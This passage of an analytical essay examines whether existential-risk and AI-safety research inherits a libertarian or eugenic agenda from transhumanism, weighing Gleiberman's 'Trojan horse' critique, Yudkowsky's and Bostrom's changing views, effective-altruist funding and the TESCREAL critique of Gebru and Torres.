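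Some evidence suggests that such a wing exists. Hughes surveyed the members of the World Transhumanist Association when he was its secretary general. In the Technoprogressive Hub interview, he recalls that about 40% were on the left in some sense, about 20% were libertarians and 1 or 2% were on the far right. By contrast, more than half of those who answered the 2002 poll of the extropians list were libertarians or anarchists of some kind. Both sets of figures cover only people who chose to join and to answer, and Hughes was speaking from memory. Still, the association and the list apparently attracted very different people, even though More and other extropians helped write the association's founding declaration.

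Belief in the Singularity doesn't seem to be limited to the right either. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* reports a survey in which 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. The essay suggests that the idea of a sudden break in history may appeal to people who hope for a revolution. Hughes has also pointed out that more than sixty years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Leon Trotsky expected people to move mountains and rebuild the Earth to their own taste.

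Left-wing transhumanists have also taken up existential risk. In 2014 a dozen futurists met in Paris and wrote the Technoprogressive Declaration, which asked supporters to join movements working to reduce such risks. Their involvement is evidence against the claim that the subject belongs to libertarians.

Yet a progressive wing can exist without having much influence. Hughes wrote in 2021 that only a few thinkers still used the word "technoprogressive". He says billionaires' money changed transhumanism, and remembers people starting to talk about floating settlements beyond the reach of governments when Peter Thiel's donations began. A dozen futurists in Paris are a counterexample to the claim that transhumanist premises commit a person to libertarian politics, but not to a claim about the people who pay for AI, who are Torres's main concern.

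### What a shared origin explains

A shared origin better explains which questions people ask. As a teenager, Yudkowsky wrote that greater intelligence could end disease, hunger and death. In a 2023 essay summarised by SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen attributed all human achievements to intelligence and expected AI to add to that intelligence. Someone who believes this will naturally ask how soon machines will become more intelligent than we are, and whether they will be on our side. Someone who thinks people go hungry mainly because of wars and unequal land ownership will ask who will own the machines. Hughes asks both kinds of question, probably because he was a socialist before he was a transhumanist.

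This is a real inheritance, and critics are right to look for it, because people seldom defend a premise that everyone around them accepts. Doomers and accelerationists can argue for years about whether superintelligence will kill us without asking whether more intelligence would solve the problems they care about.

To explain which side a person takes, we need to know how likely they think a catastrophe is, what politics they brought with them and perhaps how they earn a living. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and even Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are partly after profit. Andreessen's investments don't refute his arguments, but they are a more obvious place to look for his motives than a mailing list he isn't known to have joined.

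A historian could test this with the list's archive. Around 2,000 people posted to the list, and some have since said publicly what they want governments to do about AI. If they divide between slowing it down and speeding it up in the same proportions as other technologists their age, knowing that someone was on the list should not change our guess about which side they take. If nearly all of them took one side, the critics would have found a pattern that doesn't show in the best-known cases.

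## Did the founders change their views or only their wording?

At the start of 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to build a superhuman AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building one. In 2023 Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued that transhumanists had learned to talk about safety while keeping their 1990s agenda, though most people would say Yudkowsky changed his mind. If she is right, his quarrel with Marc Andreessen matters much less than it seems to, because both sides still want superhuman AI.

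### The Trojan horse

According to Gleiberman, transhumanists had an image problem by the late 1990s because outsiders found the extropians easy to dismiss as cranks. Some transhumanists responded by presenting the same technologies as humanitarian work, an approach she calls "transhumanitarianism".

Sometimes they promised to save lives. In its 2002 fundraising texts, the Singularity Institute promised that smarter-than-human AI could directly solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, wrote that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. He concluded that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else and should get more effort than feeding starving people.

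At other times the founders warned that the technologies might destroy humanity, and offered to make them safe. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, meaning that people admit a project's flaws early so that critics have less to expose. She thinks the warnings also made the technologies look inevitable. If superintelligence is coming regardless, people can choose only between a safe one and a dangerous one, and nobody asks whether they want it. She compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans' fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead helped drive an arms race.

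Effective altruism then took the agenda to people who would never have read Max More. Gleiberman calls the movement a Trojan horse for the way it did this. Newcomers first heard about malaria nets and helping strangers in distant countries. Once they accepted that distance in space didn't matter, the movement's leaders asked them to ignore distance in time as well, and so to care about AI and extinction.

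To show that the contents stayed the same, Gleiberman compares the extropians' goals with the projects that the FTX Future Fund offered to pay for in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the fund until it collapsed that November. Her comparison is a footnote that directs readers to both lists without matching the items. The lists partly overlap. The fund was interested in AI and in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Robin Hanson had promoted such markets in *Extropy* in the early 1990s, so this idea has a documented extropian source. Both lists also mention space, though the extropians wanted to settle it and the fund wanted rules for governing it. But the fund also wanted better protective equipment for pandemics and a stronger treaty against biological weapons, neither of which appears in More's Principles. The fund's areas of interest did not include freezing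 the dead or shrinking the state, both of which More cared about a great deal.

### What Hughes advised

Gleiberman's best evidence of a deliberate strategy is the essay by James Hughes, which urged transhumanists to take safety seriously. A sentence near the end, which she doesn't quote, supports her even more than the ones she does. Hughes wrote that public policy could address people's worries about new technology, "slowing innovation in the short term, but facilitating it in the long term." Trade unions, he noted, are less likely to fight automation when their members can expect retraining and a safety net. He had already made a similar case on the extropians list in 2001, telling subscribers in *Why democratic transhumanism* that transhumanists could "reassure the public" by showing how governments might regulate each technology. Hughes was recommending caution as a way to get the technology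 sooner, as Gleiberman says.

But Hughes, as a socialist, also wanted regulation and redistribution for their own sake. Libertarians thought he meant it. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that he wanted to graft "left-wing social democratic ideology" onto transhumanism. A reviewer who thought the proposals were only public relations would have had little reason to object to them.

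Hughes also let his opponents read his strategy by posting the abstract to the extropians list, where subscribers argued about it in January 2002. One subscriber suspected a trick of the opposite kind, and asked whether the founders of the World Transhumanist Association were trying to "sneak in libertarianism through the back door". The association presented itself as politically neutral, yet it held that people had a moral right to transform themselves, which sounded libertarian to him. So transhumanists already suspected one another of disguising their politics, though they disagreed about which politics those were.

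### Telling a new belief from a new label

Suppose a brewer starts giving speeches against drunkenness. He may have changed his mind about alcohol, or he may have a weaker beer to sell. His speeches alone won't tell us which, since he would give much the same ones in either case, but there is other evidence to examine.

One test of whether a brewer has changed his mind about alcohol is whether his new view forbids what he used to want. If he campaigns to close breweries, including his own, he probably has, but he could campaign for "responsible drinking" and still sell as much beer as ever. His view is also more likely to be sincere if it loses him money or friends, or if he says the same thing at dinner with other brewers, who need no reassurance. If he still hopes that everyone will drink happily once somebody invents a harmless beer, he has changed his mind about brewing now but not about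 what he ultimately wants.

None of these tests is conclusive. People can demand a ban that they know no government will pass, and an unpopular opinion can bring fame as well as enemies. The tests may also give different results, which raises the question of which part of a person's view changed.

### Yudkowsky

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky invited the extropians list to read a new plan for reaching the Singularity (*SITE*, 2000). In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he treated danger as a reason to hurry, since he still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

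Yudkowsky therefore wanted his supporters to resist any attempt to regulate AI research, and to evade the regulations if they passed. The project might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He most feared that the directors of his future institute would lose their nerve just before the machine was ready and meddle with its design. When he asked who should decide how to program it, he answered, "Well, me, of course", though he added that in general it should be whoever knew the most about the AI.

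When he first revised his views, he became more impatient. After the Singularity Institute opened that July, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete, because a small private team might be able to build the AI with fewer resources than he had thought.

The larger change took several years, and Yudkowsky described it in a series of blog posts in 2008. As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, which is why he had thought meddling was more dangerous than haste. Around 2000 he began to wonder what would happen if he was wrong, and he started designing safeguards that he still didn't expect to need. He gradually came to believe that an AI would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, however clever it became, and that success in his original project would have been a disaster. He wrote that the only rule that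 could have saved his younger self was to refuse to proceed until he knew the ground was safe.

Even then Yudkowsky did not want to halt AI development. By about 2011 the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to "mitigating catastrophic risks" from AI, but its researchers still hoped to find a safe way to build a superintelligence. In 2022 Yudkowsky announced that he no longer expected anyone to find a safe way in time. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for stopping the development of superintelligence.

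| Question | *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When should people build superhuman AI? | By 2010, preferably by 2005 | Not with anything like current methods |
| What about laws against it? | Oppose them, and evade them if they pass | Adopt them worldwide |
| Should researchers share their methods? | Yes, give the core software away | No, make it illegal to publish ways of making AI more powerful |
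| How much computing power should people have? | As much as possible, so keep chips improving | No more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring |

If the book's proposals had been law in 2000, nearly everything in the plan would have been a crime. Gleiberman says transhumanists replaced "Friendly AI" with "AI safety", and the two phrases are close. But her argument doesn't explain why a founder wants to outlaw his former project.

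It is harder to judge how much Yudkowsky lost by warning about AI. In 2000 he expected AI to create an industry, and he thought the people working towards the Singularity would be more useful if they were "filthy rich". A ban would put an end to that. It is also embarrassing to admit that you might have killed everyone, particularly when you want people to trust your judgement about AI. But his warnings have since brought him a far larger audience than his optimism did, along with an invitation to speak at TED and a bestseller. His willingness to accept these losses is therefore better evidence that he was sincere in about 2003, when hardly anyone outside his circle was listening, than that he is sincere now.

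Yudkowsky expressed worry even among the extropians, who needed no reassurance. When Hughes accused them of dismissing catastrophe, Yudkowsky reminded the list that during its debate on grey goo he could claim "the most worried outlook" of anyone. He resented the suggestion that a religious longing for the end of the world explained his beliefs, and told Hughes to answer the technical arguments instead. The list was open to strangers, so these posts are weaker evidence of his private views than personal letters would be, but he would have gained little by frightening the extropians if his aim was to calm the public.

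The plan of 2000 also records how Yudkowsky meant to present his ideas to outsiders, and here Gleiberman has a point, because it shows that at least one founder thought carefully about packaging. Yudkowsky distinguished between introductions for newcomers and fuller documents for readers who followed the links. In an introduction, a writer could leave out the more shocking prospects, such as an AI rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule. But the writer must not say anything untrue, and someone who later read the whole story should not feel deceived. Yudkowsky also hoped that most people wouldn't hear about the Singularity until it was too late to interfere. However, Gleiberman describes transhumanists who play up the danger, whereas Yudkowsky advised playing down how strange the future would be.

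Yudkowsky has kept his final aim. When someone asked him in 2023 how many people it would be acceptable to let die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Émile Torres quotes this in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* as a sign that Yudkowsky would sacrifice billions of people to that aim. Yudkowsky was describing the worst outcome he would accept, which doesn't mean he is indifferent to those deaths. He does still cite reaching the stars when he explains why survival matters.

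Yudkowsky therefore changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do and what governments should allow, but he still hopes for the same future for humanity. If Gleiberman means that hope when she writes of a "core agenda", she is right about him. An official deciding whether to license an AI laboratory would care much more about the views he changed.

### Bostrom

Evidence that Nick Bostrom changed his mind is much harder to find. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. The next year, in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he recommended "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible." His reason was the same as Yudkowsky's in 2000. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then superintelligence,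 whereas a friendly superintelligence could protect them from nanotechnology.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers that AI was extremely dangerous, and some thought he opposed building it. Gleiberman is right that they misread him. In 2015 Bostrom told the *Washington Post* that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

In his 2026 paper on timing, which counts only the interests of people already alive, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. This is close to his advice of 2003, although he now worries about ageing instead of nanotechnology. But "Astronomical Waste" had put safety far ahead of speed, and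 he doesn't offer the timing paper as his full view of what to do, which weakens the suspicion that he kept his conclusion and just replaced the argument for it.

Bostrom's concern with safety, then, at most meant postponing what he wanted in 2002. He gave up little for it, since he built an Oxford institute and a successful career on the subject. The 2026 paper has probably done him more harm, because it dismayed some of the people who had followed him into the field, but he risked their goodwill for a view he had held for more than twenty years.

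All this fits Gleiberman's claim that the agenda stayed the same, but it fits her image of the Trojan horse much less well, because Bostrom stated his aims openly. In *Transhumanism*, a 2004 essay whose subtitle asks whether it is the world's most dangerous idea, he defended the movement by name and praised its "positive and inclusive vision". He did follow Hughes's recommendation to stress that enhancements should be widely available and affordable. But he described the same ambitions to philosophers and newspaper reporters that he had described to the extropians. His private letters might show otherwise, but nothing he has published suggests that he was hiding a goal.

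### Donors and effective altruists

Gleiberman's strongest evidence about final aims comes from younger writers. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that if humanity never built AGI and never used the resources of space, the tragedy would be comparable to being wiped out by AGI. She also quotes an effective altruist who feared a "disappointing future" in which nothing especially bad happens but people never leave the solar system. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the same idea, and these writers clearly took it from him or from people around him.

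Gleiberman infers that such people will never ask anyone to stop. She writes that, on their view, not creating AGI "is simply not an option", and that effective altruists think banning it would be wrong-headed. But seven years after Soares wrote that sentence, he and Yudkowsky published their book, which calls for a ban. Someone can believe that never building a superintelligence would be a tragedy and still want to forbid building one for as long as doing so would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide ban in *Time*, a few days before the start of the month in which Gleiberman's paper is dated.

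Inoculation has a more general problem as an explanation. Gleiberman counts transhumanists' praise for a technology as advocacy and their warnings against it as a cleverer form of advocacy. If people would issue the same warnings whether or not they were sincere, we can't use the warnings to judge their sincerity. She needs to find behaviour that a sincere person would be unlikely to show, and the best place to look is probably what people did with their money.

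Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the hope of making AI safer. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which started a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also supported the roboticist Pieter Abbeel's work on AI safety, and in 2020 a company he had co-founded was making robots to replace warehouse workers. Open Philanthropy gave about $8.3 million for research on ageing and nearly $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains, work that Gleiberman considers a first step towards digital minds.

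These grants support the charge that money meant for safety helped to speed up AI. The charge is serious whatever the donors believed, and many people who worry about AI now make it themselves. But Gleiberman allows that the harm may have been inadvertent, and an inadvertent result is poor evidence of a plan. The other grants are ambiguous too, because governments also fund research on ageing and the brain. One of her examples is evidence against the repackaging theory, which says these people don't try to stop any kind of research. She lists several grants to the biologist Kevin Esvelt as money for new biotechnology, but he has campaigned against programmes that search the wild for viruses capable of starting pandemics.

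The donors' financial interests are a better reason for suspicion. Some of the people who pay for AI safety have also invested in AI companies, and they lose nothing by being known for their concern as long as those companies keep growing. Supporting a halt to AI development would show that a donor put safety ahead of those investments, but most of these donors have not yet faced that choice.

The Trojan horse comparison also requires concealment. Gleiberman can fairly point to introductions to effective altruism that discussed malaria and left AI for later. But the Singularity Institute was open about wanting charitable money. In a 2011 fundraising appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, it promised to publish documents "making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy."

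The people the institute hoped to persuade were slow to accept its case. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on the charity evaluator's blog, explains that readers had asked several times whether the institute deserved a donation. The writer knew of its work only from reading two blogs and talking to its president. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, published a long explanation of why he would not recommend giving the institute money. Over the next few years he came to take the risk from AI much more seriously, and he then ran Open Philanthropy while it spent heavily on the subject. Because he first argued publicly against funding the institute, persuasion explains his conduct better than a plot to smuggle transhumanism into charity does, though he may have been persuaded of something false.

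One of Gleiberman's criticisms doesn't depend on anybody's motives, because a sincere person can make the mistake it describes as easily as a cunning one. She borrows it from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who objected to arguments that begin with "if this technology were possible" and end with "so we must prepare for it now". Such arguments treat a mere possibility as an urgent problem and give it priority over more certain ones. Bostrom argued this way in 2003 when he wrote that the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years deserved serious attention because nobody could rule it out. He chose a good example, given the progress since then, but the objection is still fair to raise against the next scenario.

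### Researchers who had nothing to repackage

A field can also change because new people join, even if no one already in it changes their mind. Beard and Torres's 2020 history describes existential-risk research this way. The first wave was openly transhumanist. The second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, and its members argued from the value of future generations. The third came from contact with other subjects, including disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers pay more attention to how societies fail and how an ordinary disaster might spread through food supplies or trade.

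In 2021, for example, Lara Mani and two colleagues at Cambridge's centre for existential risk studied volcanoes. They pointed out that an eruption beside a busy shipping lane or a cluster of undersea cables could cause a global catastrophe, even if it were much smaller than the very large eruptions people usually worry about. There is no sign that these researchers ever wanted the Singularity, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were sincere in giving it up. Even if Gleiberman were right about every founder, we would learn nothing from that about what these researchers are trying to achieve.

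She might answer that people can advance an agenda without sharing it, just as the Trojans pulled the horse into the city themselves. On this view, a volcanologist lends respectability to a field whose best-known members are thinking about other galaxies. This is possible, partly because the waves overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are still writing, and second-wave donors have paid for third-wave work. Cremer and Kemp also thought that first-wave ideas still dominated the field.

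But by the same reasoning, anyone who took a grant would be complicit. It is better to ask whether the work would be worth doing for someone who rejected the founders' aims. A shipping company with no interest in a posthuman future would still want to know about Mani's research on volcanoes, but it would have no use for an estimate of how many digital minds could live around a star. Both count as existential-risk research, so a critic who says that "the field" has only changed its wording needs to say which part they mean.

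## Does descent from eugenics count against the field today?

The best-known attack on the field's ancestry traces it past the extropians to the eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving a population by influencing who has children. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer by Émile Torres, describes two forms. Positive eugenicists encouraged people they considered superior to have more children, for example through "better baby" contests, while negative eugenicists tried to prevent people they considered inferior from having any. California forcibly sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s. The Nazis, who had studied California's programme, sterilised more than 400,000, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

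*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how critics use this history against people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend. Some critics trace all of alignment's concerns to eugenics, and some think the ideologies behind alignment undermine its moral and intellectual legitimacy.

### From Galton to AGI in four steps

In their 2024 paper on the TESCREAL bundle, Timnit Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. Their argument has four steps:

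1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other movements in the bundle grew out of transhumanism or are closely tied to it.
3. The eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread in these movements.
4. So the people trying to build AGI are continuing a eugenic project.

According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the push for AGI had written, collected investigative reporting on projects and funding, and drew on existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Such sources can show what particular people believed and who paid them. They are less suited to the third step, which requires some idea of how many people hold an attitude, because none of them is a survey.

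In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Torres, Gebru said that eugenics had been her main interest from the start and that she was surprised to find AGI directly linked to it. Her example was Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book she described as the first on AGI, and who hoped to create minds that went beyond the human. This example links AGI directly to transhumanism, but it links AGI to eugenics only if transhumanism is a kind of eugenics, a claim Torres called uncontroversial in the same conversation.

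### Julian Huxley's part

The main evidence for the first step comes from the biologist Julian Huxley. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he wrote that the whole human species could transcend itself if it wished, and he proposed the word as a name for that belief. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The essay came out two years before his presidency, although Globaia says he developed transhumanism while president. The discrepancy hardly matters, because Huxley was already arguing for eugenics in the 1930s.

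But as Torres acknowledges in Truthdig, Huxley decided in the 1930s, after watching the Nazis rise, that eugenicists should reject racism. A transhumanist who learned everything from Huxley would therefore have picked up both an enthusiasm for improving human heredity and an argument against racial prejudice. If racism is common among transhumanists today, Huxley's influence doesn't explain it well.

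He didn't invent the word either. The historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak found it in a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian lawyer and philosopher, who took it from Dante. In the *Paradiso*, Dante made up an Italian verb for passing beyond the human on the way to God. The extropians could also have picked up the vocabulary from FM-2030, a futurist who knew some of them personally and was calling people "transhuman" by the 1970s.

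Gebru and Torres are partly right about the history of the idea, which matters more than the history of the word. Bostrom's history of transhumanism names Huxley and Haldane among its forerunners. But *TESCREAL*, Torres's later reference entry, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Its founder, Nikolai Fedorov, wanted science to resurrect everyone who has ever lived, which is nearly the opposite of deciding who deserves to be born.

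The second step is weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Extropianism was a form of transhumanism, so that link needs no further argument. Effective altruism owes at least as much to Peter Singer's writing on famine as to transhumanism. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism don't have to be transhumanist, although she thought longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists. She saw a utilitarian wish to maximise something in all seven movements. Utilitarianism is older than eugenics, and people have used it to argue for prison reform and votes for women as well as for worse causes.

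### Would free choice make it different?

Transhumanists usually reply that the old eugenicists coerced people, whereas transhumanists want individuals to decide for themselves. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemned the coercion in twentieth-century eugenics and rejected its assumptions about race and class. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post by a longtermist who worries about increasing inequality, still calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics.

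Gebru and Torres draw the distinction differently. They say first-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children, while second-wave eugenicists hope to change people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other new technologies. Neither definition requires coercion, so a couple who choose among their own embryos can count as second-wave eugenicists. Philosophers who write about "liberal eugenics" use the word in a similarly broad way. This usage is legitimate, but most people's horror of eugenics comes from the sterilisations and murders, so anyone who applies the word to a couple at a fertility clinic has to show separately that what the couple are doing is wrong.

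Torres tries to show this by arguing that liberal eugenics would be illiberal in practice, reducing freedom, making societies more uniform and increasing inequality. This could happen even if no law required parents to select embryos. If most parents in a town paid for embryos with a better chance of high exam results, the others might feel they had little choice but to do the same. Insurers might also ask why a couple had knowingly had a child with an expensive illness.

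Some defenders of enhancement have also moved from choice towards duty. Lakshmanan (2018), in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, observes that Bostrom, John Harris and Julian Savulescu leave the use of biotechnology to individuals but still speak of obligation. Savulescu once argued that "moral bioenhancement", the use of biology to make people behave better, should be mandatory. Yudkowsky took a middle course when asked in 2012 how he would design a eugenics programme. He suggested taxing or paying parents according to how much their child was likely to cost or benefit society. Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise and not a serious proposal. The scheme would not force anyone to have children or to stop, but it would put a price on each child, which many people would find nearly as ugly as coercion.

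Free choices can also have unequal results. Companies now sell tests that they say can predict which embryos will become intelligent children. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* points out that the genetic studies behind such products include far too few people from Africa, the most genetically diverse continent. Although nobody intended it, the predictions will probably be least reliable for families of African descent.

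So the distinction between force and choice is less secure than transhumanists suggest, but it remains large. A woman who refuses an embryo test can still have children, which California made impossible for the women it sterilised. The dispute is also mainly about reproductive medicine, so someone who wants to ban embryo selection can consistently spend a career trying to prevent nuclear war.

### The email and the apology

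The third step concerns attitudes today. Torres's best-known evidence for it is the racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropians list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, Bostrom offered a blunt sentence about the intelligence of Black people, said that he liked it and thought it was true, and explained that he meant it as a claim about average IQ. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected other people to hear the sentence. His point was that he liked such bluntness but that it might be a poor strategy with outsiders.

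Torres found the email in 2022 and wrote to the participants in the discussion, one of whom confirmed that it was genuine. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and healthcare for some differences in people's abilities. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave that debate to others.

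Bostrom also wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". This is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he believed the claim. He may have meant that he never felt the contempt the email expressed, but he didn't explain this in the apology. Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote. Bostrom's failure to call the claim false is some evidence for this, since someone who had come to reject it would have had good reason to say so in an apology. The evidence isn't strong, because someone who no longer had an opinion might have written the same thing.

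After an investigation, the University of Oxford told Bostrom in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it thought his apology sincere, according to a passage he added to the apology. Investigators who questioned him could judge his sincerity better than readers of the apology could, but Bostrom reproduced only their conclusions, so nobody else can examine how they reached them.

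Effective altruists argued at length about Bostrom's apology, and one thread listed on the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page has 211 comments. A commenter on *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* found the apology insincere because it didn't make clear whether Bostrom thought the email was wrong or merely bad publicity. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, one of the most popular posts on the subject, Habiba Banu (2023) wrote that debating race and IQ was exceptionally hard for her emotionally. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's words.

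In 1985 Singer and a co-author argued that parents and doctors should be allowed to end the lives of some severely disabled infants. Torres writes that no effective altruist complained about this, because eugenic ideas had become normal among them. The response to Bostrom's email shows that effective altruists do complain about some offensive views, but it doesn't show that they would have complained if he had made the same claim politely.

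### Falling intelligence as an existential risk

Six years after the email, Bostrom's paper on existential risks included an entry on "dysgenic" pressures, which lower a population's inherited abilities because less able people have more children. He classed them as a possible "crunch", a permanent failure to become posthuman. He wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If that continued long enough, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he named *homo philoprogenitus*, the lover of many offspring.

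Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* noted that critics had called this concern eugenicist. Torres adds that fears of dysgenic decline once led governments to restrict immigration, ban interracial marriage and forcibly sterilise people. Torres suspects that Bostrom's phrase "in some places" refers to race, because white people had lower birth rates than other groups at the time. The phrase could equally refer to differences in education within one country.

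Torres's quotation stops before Bostrom's answer to the worry. Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising dramatically for a century, and that human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the question moot. His answer makes the passage much less sinister, but it is still a clue, because eugenicists used the word "dysgenic" constantly. People who try to list every possible catastrophe will include some unlikely ones, and which ones they think of depends on what they have read.

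A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg is more troubling. They wrote that IQ is negatively correlated with fertility in many modern societies, and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers reported that Black people scored lower than white people on vocabulary tests, and claimed that earlier researchers had missed the dysgenic trend partly because they left out people who weren't white. Citing a paper for one finding doesn't commit anyone to the rest of it, but Bostrom and Sandberg had publicly rejected racial eugenics, and they could have looked for newer sources or told readers what was in this one.

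Other people in these circles have taken up the subject more recently. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists and effective altruists admire, has written that dysgenic decline is real but probably too slow to be apocalyptic. In 2019 Yudkowsky tweeted his alarm at reports of falling IQ scores in Norway. Torres counts the tweet as evidence of comfort with eugenics, though Yudkowsky was pointing out that the fall occurred within families and so could not be due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction. Among people who study existential risk professionally, the worry seems to have faded, and Toby Ord's table of the main risks in *The Precipice* does not include it.

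### What the great-grandfather leaves out

*Against TESCREALISM*, the best-known reply, argues that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather would not make you a eugenicist. The blogger complains that Torres treats beliefs as though they could be inherited through any number of generations, so that if a eugenicist starts one movement, which mixes with a second, which mixes with a third, the third counts as eugenicist too. John Rawls, the most influential political philosopher of the last century, is a counterexample. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that a society should at least preserve its general level of natural abilities and prevent serious defects from spreading. The blogger asks whether we should therefore discount every idea that came from Rawls, and hardly anyone would say yes.

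The reply works against anyone who goes straight from the first two steps to the fourth. But people choose which texts to teach and which founders to honour, which they can't do with a great-great-grandfather. A better comparison would be a family firm whose founder refused to hire Catholics. His great-granddaughter may not share his prejudice, but if the firm still uses his application form, somebody should check whether it asks about religion.

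More importantly, the reply does not address the third step. Current prejudice was not among the reasons the blogger was answering, but discriminatory attitudes are one of the bundle's four main features in the 2024 paper. Torres had already published much of the evidence in Truthdig. If an organisation scores people by IQ today, that reflects on the organisation itself, and it would be just as objectionable without any historical link to Galton.

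The ancestry can still suggest where to look in the field today, for instance at how people talk about intelligence, disability and birth rates. If there is a pattern, the ancestry might also explain it. But DAIR's claim that prejudice persists "as a result" of these roots is causal and needs its own evidence.

The prejudice could have other causes. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'* describes a problem that extends beyond existential-risk research, so the field's researchers may have picked up such ideas from the industry around them. People who did very well on tests at school may also tend to overrate tests, whatever they have read. Singer's views on disabled infants come from his utilitarianism, not from Huxley. If the eugenicist inheritance is responsible, prejudice should be more common among people closer to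 transhumanism, such as former extropians, than among effective altruists who work on malaria. Comparing the two groups would be a first step in testing the "as a result" claim.

### From a few people to a whole field

Torres's catalogue is long, but the items in it are evidence about different people, and some say very little about anyone in existential-risk research.

| Evidence | What it can show |
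|---|---|
| Bostrom's email, 1996 | What one founder was willing to write at 23 |
| A racist pamphlet by the extropians at MIT, 1997 | Attitudes in one student group at the time |
| Sandberg and Savulescu's use of data from *The Bell Curve* | Two scholars relied on a book notorious for its claims about race |
| Alexander's leaked email on group differences in intelligence | The private opinion of one influential blogger |
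| The podcaster Sam Harris's praise for William MacAskill's book | Very little about what MacAskill thinks of race |
| An IQ-based scoring system for people, tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism | How an organisation considered ranking people |

The argument from Harris's praise is the clearest case of guilt by association. Harris promoted the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and later recommended MacAskill's book. MacAskill need not agree with Murray to accept a recommendation from Harris. *Against TESCREALISM* makes the same point about money, since a donation from Peter Thiel to the Red Cross would not give its staff Thiel's opinions. But people choose whom to invite and whose praise to print. If an institute kept inviting people who believe in racial differences in intelligence, and never invited their critics, that would be a reason to question its judgement,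 but it would not show that its staff shared the belief.

The scoring system is better evidence than any single remark because it concerns how an organisation might have made decisions. Globaia quotes a description of it by Carla Cremer, who wrote a critique of the field's definitions with Luke Kemp. A candidate with an IQ of 100, the average, would lose points, and only people with an IQ above 120 could gain any. The system gave low values to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI. The Centre tested the system but may never have used it to choose anybody. A historian would want to know who designed it, how long it lasted and who objected.

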